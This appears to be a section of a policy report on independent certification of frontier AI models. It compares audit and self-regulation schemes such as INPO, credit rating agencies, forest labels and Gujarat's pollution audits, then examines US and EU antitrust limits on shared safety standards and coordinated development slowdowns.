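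Safety improved a great deal in INPO's first years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. However, every operator belonged to INPO and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so researchers have no comparison group for measuring INPO's contribution. The two bodies also shared some failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

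King and Lenox note that nuclear operators were few and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would be examining a direct competitor's products. Peer review might still work for security practices or incident response, where one company's failure hurts the others, but it would be much harder to arrange for an unreleased model.

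### Credit ratings and who pays for them

In his essay for Cohere, Gomez uses the credit-rating agencies to argue against approving only a small group of AI evaluators. In 1975, the SEC recognised three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules. A broker could hold less capital against bonds that these agencies rated highly, so companies that issued bonds needed the ratings whether or not investors trusted them. Gomez says that the SEC never published criteria for joining the list and that it still had only three agencies 25 years later.

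The SEC recognised four more credit rating agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. Each agency wrote its own rating criteria, and from the early 1970s the big agencies increasingly charged issuers instead of investors. The SEC had little power to supervise them until Congress passed a law in 2006. By then, they had given top ratings to large numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

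Gomez complains that the list was closed and that the issuers paid. The evidence against issuer payment is stronger. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged issuers and the other investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

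Opening the list may have made matters worse, because an issuer with more agencies to choose from had a better chance of finding a lenient one. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two larger agencies' ratings became more generous and less useful for predicting defaults.

Certification can become lax even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If a developer must use one of them, its unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of being certified. If it can ask all three and publish only a favourable result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Bond issuers could do something similar by seeking preliminary opinions from several credit rating agencies and paying only the one they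 chose. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment up front.

Gomez's comparison with rating agencies fits the Authority if the Authority approves a short list of auditors and lets developers choose and pay them. The Authority would be worse in one respect, because the industry being audited would decide who could become an auditor, while bond issuers never decided who could become a rating agency. It would also be less dangerous in one way for now, because no law requires its certificate and a bank can ignore it. That protection would disappear if a government wrote the Authority's list into its own rules, as the SEC did with the rating agencies.

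### Two labels for timber

Competition between certifiers had a different effect in forestry. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Its three equal chambers represent environmental, social and economic interests, so timber companies can't outvote the other two groups. The American Forest & Paper Association responded in the mid-1990s with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). The association wrote the SFI's rules and required its members to take part. At first, companies reported on their own compliance.

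Campaigners pressed large retailers to prefer FSC wood, and in 1999 the hardware chain Home Depot promised to favour certified timber. The SFI then had to persuade buyers that its label was credible. It introduced independent audits, split from the trade association, and gave environmental and social representatives equal places alongside industry on its board. The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparisons of the two schemes had helped to raise the industry's standard.

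The FSC also changed its labelling rules, partly because it needed more certified wood and more companies willing to use its label. At first, all the wood in a labelled product had to come from certified forests. Under the later "FSC Mix" label, a product can qualify with 70 per cent certified or recycled material if the rest does not come from the worst sources, such as illegal logging. This loosened the requirements for labelled products but not those for certified forests.

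In both schemes the forest company hires and pays the auditor, and the main penalty is losing the label. Yet competition pushed the industry scheme towards stricter rules, while competition among rating agencies seems to have made ratings more generous. Retailers chose between the timber labels, and campaigners told them which one was stronger, whereas the rating agencies were chosen by issuers who wanted high ratings. Competition among AI certifiers would probably raise standards if banks and hospitals chose the certifier and could tell which ones were stricter, but lower them if developers chose and customers accepted any certificate.

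Stricter certification standards don't guarantee healthier forests. In 2018, Allen Blackman and two colleagues compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico and found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. Most of the evidence that competition improved forest certification is about the schemes' rules and enforcement rather than the condition of the forests.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

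The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there have had to submit an annual audit to the state's pollution regulator. The state set the pollution limits, but each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

The system's rules included sensible protections. An audit team could inspect at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification for inaccurate reports and close a factory that broke the rules. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were clearly not taking all the measurements.

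Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They assigned 233 to the new system at random and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
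- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

For the last of these, the researchers divided the gap between the two readings for each pollutant by how much that pollutant normally varied. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

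Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Many auditors were apparently choosing a number that would pass without looking suspicious.

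Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but its auditors still reported more readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms still reported higher pollution under the new system than under the old one. Better pay and checks had made them more truthful, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

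The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. The dirtiest had good reason to take an accurate report seriously, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about one factory in ten.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Fixed payment alone might have failed if factories had bribed the auditors, for example, and surprise checks alone would have left auditors hoping to be rehired. Evidence from the second year suggests that accuracy bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random. Most of the factories made textiles, and all were small or medium-sized.

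Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to change how the law worked. In 2015 it issued new guidelines that required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the revised scheme included a predetermined fee and independent rechecks.

Rechecks matter because a severe penalty does little if nobody expects to face it. Suppose a recheck would always expose a false pass, and that giving one would bring Larkfield's assessor $100,000 in future business. If the chance of a recheck is 20 per cent, the risk of losing accreditation deters the assessor when accreditation is worth more than $500,000. At 1 per cent, accreditation has to be worth more than $10 million. Gujarat's old rules included this penalty but made detection unlikely.

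### Developers' own safety commitments

AI certification has no track record yet, but developers have already written safety rules for themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours a public regulator, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Several public examples support this claim, though some are more serious than others.

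Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

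Anthropic gave its reasons openly. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

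Developers can also reinterpret a commitment without rewriting it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. In 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a detailed safety report. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

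Developers controlled the rules in these cases, so the cases don't show how an independent certifier would treat such rules. Supporters of the Authority can cite Anthropic's decision as evidence for their plan, since the company objected to stopping alone.

But if a shared test threatened to delay all the founders' models while Meta or a Chinese developer carried on, each founder could repeat Anthropic's argument for relaxing it.

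### What went with strictness

| Scheme | Who wrote the criteria | Who paid for the checks | Main sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Trade association | Members, mainly through self-assessment | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | No improvement in pollution, possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Trade association | Members | Loss of membership | Certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
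| INPO | Operators' institute | All operators jointly | Higher premiums, with NRC shutdown behind them | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| Credit ratings before 2006 | Each agency | Issuers | Loss of SEC recognition, a weak threat | Widespread downgrades of top-rated mortgage securities |
| FSC | Three equal chambers | Forest companies | Loss of the label | Demanding rules; no detected effect on deforestation in Mexico |
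| SFI | Trade association at first | Forest companies | Expulsion or loss of the label | Stricter rules under pressure from buyers |
| Gujarat, old system | State | Each factory | Closure; loss of auditor's certification | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new system | State | Central pool | The same, plus lower pay for inaccurate auditors | Far fewer false reports and less pollution |

The record does not support a general rule that industry-funded certifiers become lax. INPO was apparently quite strict even though all its money came from the industry, while Gujarat's old system produced false reports in bulk even though its criteria were public. It mattered more whether the assessed company could choose its checker and whether failing had expensive consequences. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which gives the views of a King and Lenox co-author,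 similarly says that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

Only the Gujarat experiment used random assignment, so it deserves more weight than the others on whether auditors report honestly. It did not test whether the state had set the right pollution limits. The Authority could copy the experiment's audit system without help from Congress. Developers could pay into a common fund, an independent office could assign the assessors, and another team could repeat some of the tests. But the Authority would lack the regulator's power to cut off a factory's electricity, and without some equivalent, an accurate report might change very little.

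The rechecks would also be hard to copy. In Gujarat, two competent engineers could measure the same chimney the same way and expect similar results. If a second team found more break-ins than Larkfield's assessor had reported, the assessor might have lied, or the second team might have used better tools. Punishing the assessor would be fair only if the criteria had specified the tools and the number of attempts.

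An AI certifier could handle this by running two kinds of recheck. A second team would repeat the official test exactly to see whether the assessor had reported the results honestly, and a bad result should count against the assessor. Separately, researchers would attack the model however they liked to see whether the official test was missing something. A bad result there should lead to a better test and, if the danger were serious, a delay for the model.

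The small number of developers would also make suspicious patterns harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues could spot the cluster of readings just below the limit because they had hundreds of factories. If five developers each submitted two models a year, a certifier would have only ten results, and four or five just within the limit could easily be chance. Rechecking 20 per cent would mean two models a year. With so few models and such serious potential harm, it would make more sense to recheck all ten.

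The chemical studies also depended on public emissions data for both members and non-members. No comparable data exist for AI models, since developers may not know about every misuse and often keep failed tests private. If the Authority became lax, outsiders might learn of it only after an accident. Compulsory incident reports would give researchers a better chance of noticing earlier, but developers outside the Authority would have to file them too.

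The older cases are most useful for designing the relationship between a developer and its assessor, because the temptation to please a paying client doesn't depend on the technology. They help much less in deciding how many break-ins should fail a model. Even a well-designed certifier would need a sanction that members feared, but King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

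## When shared certification breaks competition law

Antitrust rules limit when a shared certification scheme can fail or expel a developer, because competitors can use either penalty to get rid of a rival. Competitors may usually write a safety standard together, but they need a justification that a court will accept if they use it to shut out a rival or limit what they sell. Courts have rejected some justifications based on safety.

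### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

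The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). Suppose Larkfield sues the founders of a consortium because they require every accredited assessor to employ at least 200 people. Larkfield must show substantial harm to competition, for example that the rule cut the number of assessors from twelve to three and doubled the price of a test. The founders can reply that large teams catch dangerous models more often. If they prove it, Larkfield can still win by showing that a rule less harmful to competition, such as an exam for assessors, would work about as well.

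A private plaintiff that wins can normally collect three times its losses. If the rule cost Larkfield $10 million, the founders would owe it $30 million, and Larkfield could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

### Three cases about safety standards

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association, which tested gas appliances in its laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Its members included gas utilities and burner manufacturers. It twice refused the seal to a ceramic burner made by Radiant Burners. The company alleged that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas for a burner without the seal.

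Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court let it proceed without deciding whether the burner was safe or the allegations were true. The alleged refusal to supply gas mattered a great deal because a customer could ignore a missing seal but could not run the burner without gas. A frontier developer depends on computing power in much the same way.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Its competitor Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay and won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and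 the society passed the question to the same chairman to answer.

The reply, on the society's letterhead, implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value. The society argued that it had gained nothing and had not approved what its volunteers did. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the volunteers had used its authority and it was in the best position to stop them.

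Larkfield could be harmed in a similar way even if no one changed the text of a standard. If an engineer from a founding developer wrote an official answer saying that one attempt per practice network was enough for hosted models but not for open-weight ones, banks might stop buying Larkfield's model the same week.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on an electrical code. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring. A committee of the National Fire Protection Association had supported allowing the pipe in the association's electrical code, which many governments adopt as law. Steel pipe producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel pipe for wiring, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

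The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic pipe was unsafe, but still held the company liable for subverting the process. On appeal, Allied argued that it had been lobbying governments, which is generally immune from antitrust claims even when the aim is to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the vote took place in a private association among people with money at stake.

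The founders of the Standards Authority could therefore lobby Congress, with little antitrust risk, for a test that Larkfield would fail. Packing one of the Authority's meetings with supporters to adopt the same test would be much riskier, even if the founders sincerely believed in the test.

Courts give standards bodies some room for error. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer sued the institute for being slow to certify its new kind of oil-well rod. A federal appeals court ruled for the institute, largely because buyers remained free to use uncertified rods.

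### What the 2004 Act protects

Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying organisation's standards work, which includes writing and interpreting a standard and using it to assess whether products conform. An organisation that loses an antitrust case over this work owes only the plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times as much, if it notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work.

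To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Authority would struggle to show balance if only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran it.

The Act does not treat an organisation's members as part of the organisation. A company that takes part in the work and stands to benefit from it remains as liable as before. If Larkfield lost $10 million, it might recover only that amount from the Authority but up to $30 million from the founders. This difference makes sense after *Hydrolevel*, in which the sales went to the competitor rather than the engineering society.

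The older statute that the 2004 Act amended can give founders some protection. It limits damages for companies in a joint research venture if they notify the agencies. Developing a new cyberattack test together could qualify, but an agreement on when to release models would be hard to describe as research.

### The European conditions

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors contain a safe harbour for standards. An agreement normally falls outside the EU's ban on restrictive agreements if:

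- any competitor in the affected market can take part in writing the standard;
- the procedure for adopting it is transparent;
- nobody has an obligation to comply with it;
- companies can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Founders may sometimes begin with a smaller group to move quickly, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones. A standard that fails a condition may still be legal. The Commission would examine its effects, and the companies could argue that consumers share in the benefits, every restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains.

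The Authority would probably leave the safe harbour if it required members to follow its release rules. Accreditation could also be a problem, because under the guidelines an exclusive right to test against a standard may restrict competition, although a temporary one may be justified to recover start-up costs. Fees should be reasonable and reflect the cost of the tests. If the founders pressed cloud providers not to host uncertified models, the Commission could treat the standard as part of a plan to exclude competitors. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

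### Four agreements with different risks

The Authority might only publish tests, or it might also decide what happens to models that fail them. The legal risk rises sharply as the founders move from measuring models to controlling their sale.

| Agreement | What lowers the risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Each developer decides for itself what to do with the result | Developers see one another's results and launch dates |
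| Common release threshold | Evidence ties the limit to serious harm | The limit happens to fall just above the founders' scores |
| Refusal to certify | Written reasons, an outside appeal and a chance to retest | Members also agree to cut off an uncertified developer |
| Coordinated slowdown | A government sets the pace by law | Competitors agree dates or limits on computing power |

Shared tests are usually the easiest to defend because they help buyers compare models and save each developer from paying to build its own. But they can still reduce competition by leaking information. If OpenAI saw that Anthropic had submitted a model for testing in March, it could guess the launch date and postpone a price cut until May. Independent staff could hold the results and give developers only what they need to fix a danger.

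Developers can also warn one another about attacks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts pointed to an earlier statement by the US agencies that antitrust law allows companies to share cybersecurity information. The statement would apply much more clearly to a warning that a new model had found a way into hospital networks than to a discussion of when to release the model.

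A common threshold goes further because it keeps some models off the market. Suppose the founders agree not to release any model that breaks into more than 10 per cent of the practice networks. Larkfield could argue that publishing the scores and letting buyers choose would do less harm to competition. The founders have a good answer. Buyers' choices may not protect other people, since a bank that buys a model is usually not the victim when someone else uses it to attack a hospital. The founders would still need evidence that 10 per cent was a sensible limit, and their case would be weaker if their own models had all scored 9 per cent, because they might have set the limit to suit themselves.

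Refusing a certificate is fairly safe if the test is honest and everyone remains free to buy the model. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court said that courts should generally condemn a joint refusal to deal without a full inquiry only when the group has market power or controls something competitors need. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could well meet that test if they agreed to deny computing power to any developer without a certificate. Section 1 covers only agreements, so it would not apply to a cloud provider acting alone, but a sufficiently dominant provider could face a monopolisation claim. In either case, plaintiffs could cite the economics of raising rivals' costs. ProMarket has already questioned whether Project Glasswing's exclusive access to Mythos complies with Section 1.

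A coordinated slowdown carries the most antitrust risk because it limits output directly. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society barred its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because arguments that competition itself is harmful should be made to Congress.

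Regulators have also acted against agreements to slow technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

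AI developers can fairly say that their case is different, because the carmakers held back a safety improvement, while the developers would hold back a dangerous product until they had made it safer. That might persuade a regulator not to sue. It is less certain to persuade a judge, because the developers would still be asking the court to accept that competition had made their products unsafe.

A developer can avoid the competition law problem by slowing down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone a major training run by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals for limits on superintelligence. Those statements alone are not an agreement, but the legal position would be very different if OpenAI had privately promised to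 postpone a run in return.

Public statements can also create legal risk. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, after the company's chief executive used an earnings call to propose ending a price war. An essay asking the government to permit safety talks is very different from such an invitation, but an essay offering to delay a particular model if two named rivals did the same would be closer to one.

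### The position in December 2026

US companies have had no general federal guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and Justice Department withdrew guidelines they had issued in 2000. The agencies thought the guidelines no longer reflected modern business or recent court decisions, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. They told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead.

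The old guidelines would have given the Authority only limited assurance. The main "antitrust safety zone", as the law firm Pillsbury describes it, generally covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, in its response to the agencies this year, proposed a limit of 25 per cent for joint research. Three founders with 10 per cent of the market each would exceed both limits.

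The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked whether companies needed guidance on sharing information and data, and on "conditional dealing with competitors", which could include selling only to developers with a certificate. The law firm Cadwalader expected AI to be among the subjects. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines.

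A court may address the slowdown first. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, writes that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly responded in agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

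The subscribers say that an agreement between companies to slow down gives them less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. If a three-month delay cost each of 20 million subscribers $5 a month in lost improvements, their losses would be $300 million, and trebled damages would be $900 million.

These figures are invented, and the subscribers may have trouble proving both the losses and the agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that even the initial complaint must include facts suggesting that competitors agreed, because similar behaviour alone is not enough. Praising an essay is weak evidence of a deal to delay products. Private messages setting dates would be much stronger evidence, and the subscribers could demand them if the case continued long enough.

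SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company split off, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision does not establish that anyone broke antitrust law.

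The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Its subpoenas ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The investigation also covers METR, the non-profit evaluator (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). It is not about coordination on safety, and neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have brought a case over such coordination.

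OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that he didn't think the companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work that would give the public confidence in AI safety. They are probably right about shared tests, but their statements do not show that the companies could also agree on a slower pace.

### Whether to grant an exemption

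Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let engineers compare what they had found in a dangerous model, whereas a broad exemption could let their employers decide together when to sell it.

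Supporters have a reasonable case. A company's lawyers may advise against a useful safety meeting because one careless remark could lead to years of litigation and triple damages. The same risk may keep away a small developer that can't afford the lawyers. Anthropic has said clearer antitrust rules would help determine how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, gave the main objection on 15 September. He said companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Gomez's charge that the leading companies want a cartel rests on the same worry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one.

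The objection is strongest against a broad exemption. Existing law already permits many shared tests and security warnings, so an exemption would matter most for release thresholds and slowdowns. These also do the most harm to competition if the founders abuse them. The exemption would also remove much of Larkfield's ability to sue just as the founders gained more control over its business.

Congress has narrower options. One is to exempt the sharing of threat information. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) says that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to do this in July, but other coverage does not seem to confirm it. Congress could also limit damages for safety talks without legalising any conduct, much as the 2004 Act does for standards organisations.

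The government could adapt section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A formal agreement would protect the developers far better than the White House's request for an industry consensus. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not excuse a price-fixing scheme.

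A law that set the pace directly would remove the need for an agreement among competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Larkfield and Google would then be obeying a regulator, and either could challenge the limit without breaking a promise to the other. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so developers who want to slow down in 2027 would still have to do it alone or find another legal route.

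If Congress grants an exemption in the meantime, it could limit the risk to smaller companies by requiring a government official at every meeting, giving excluded developers access to the records, and setting an expiry date. It could also leave joint refusals to supply a rival out of the exemption, so that companies could still be sued for them. These conditions would slow the talks a little but would not stop engineers from warning one another about a dangerous capability.

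### What would settle the question

The California case could decide whether developers can legally agree to a slowdown, which is the most important question, but only if the judge reaches it. If the judge dismisses the case because the subscribers did not allege a real agreement, the question will remain open. If the judge applies the rule of reason, the developers could present evidence about safety. A ruling that a slowdown is automatically illegal would probably end voluntary coordination on pace. Other federal courts could still disagree until the Supreme Court took a case.

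The Authority could get an answer sooner by sending its charter and draft rules to the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The request would be useful only if it included the difficult parts, such as who chooses the assessors and what happens to a developer that fails. A review need not be slow, since the agencies promised during the pandemic to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days. The European Commission can issue a guidance letter on a novel question.

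New collaboration guidelines would help more companies, especially if they included one example of competitors sharing a dangerous-capability test and another of competitors agreeing on a release date. But guidelines and review letters do not bind judges and would not stop Larkfield or a group of subscribers from suing. Only an act of Congress could protect the developers from federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs alike, and even that would not protect them from the European Commission.
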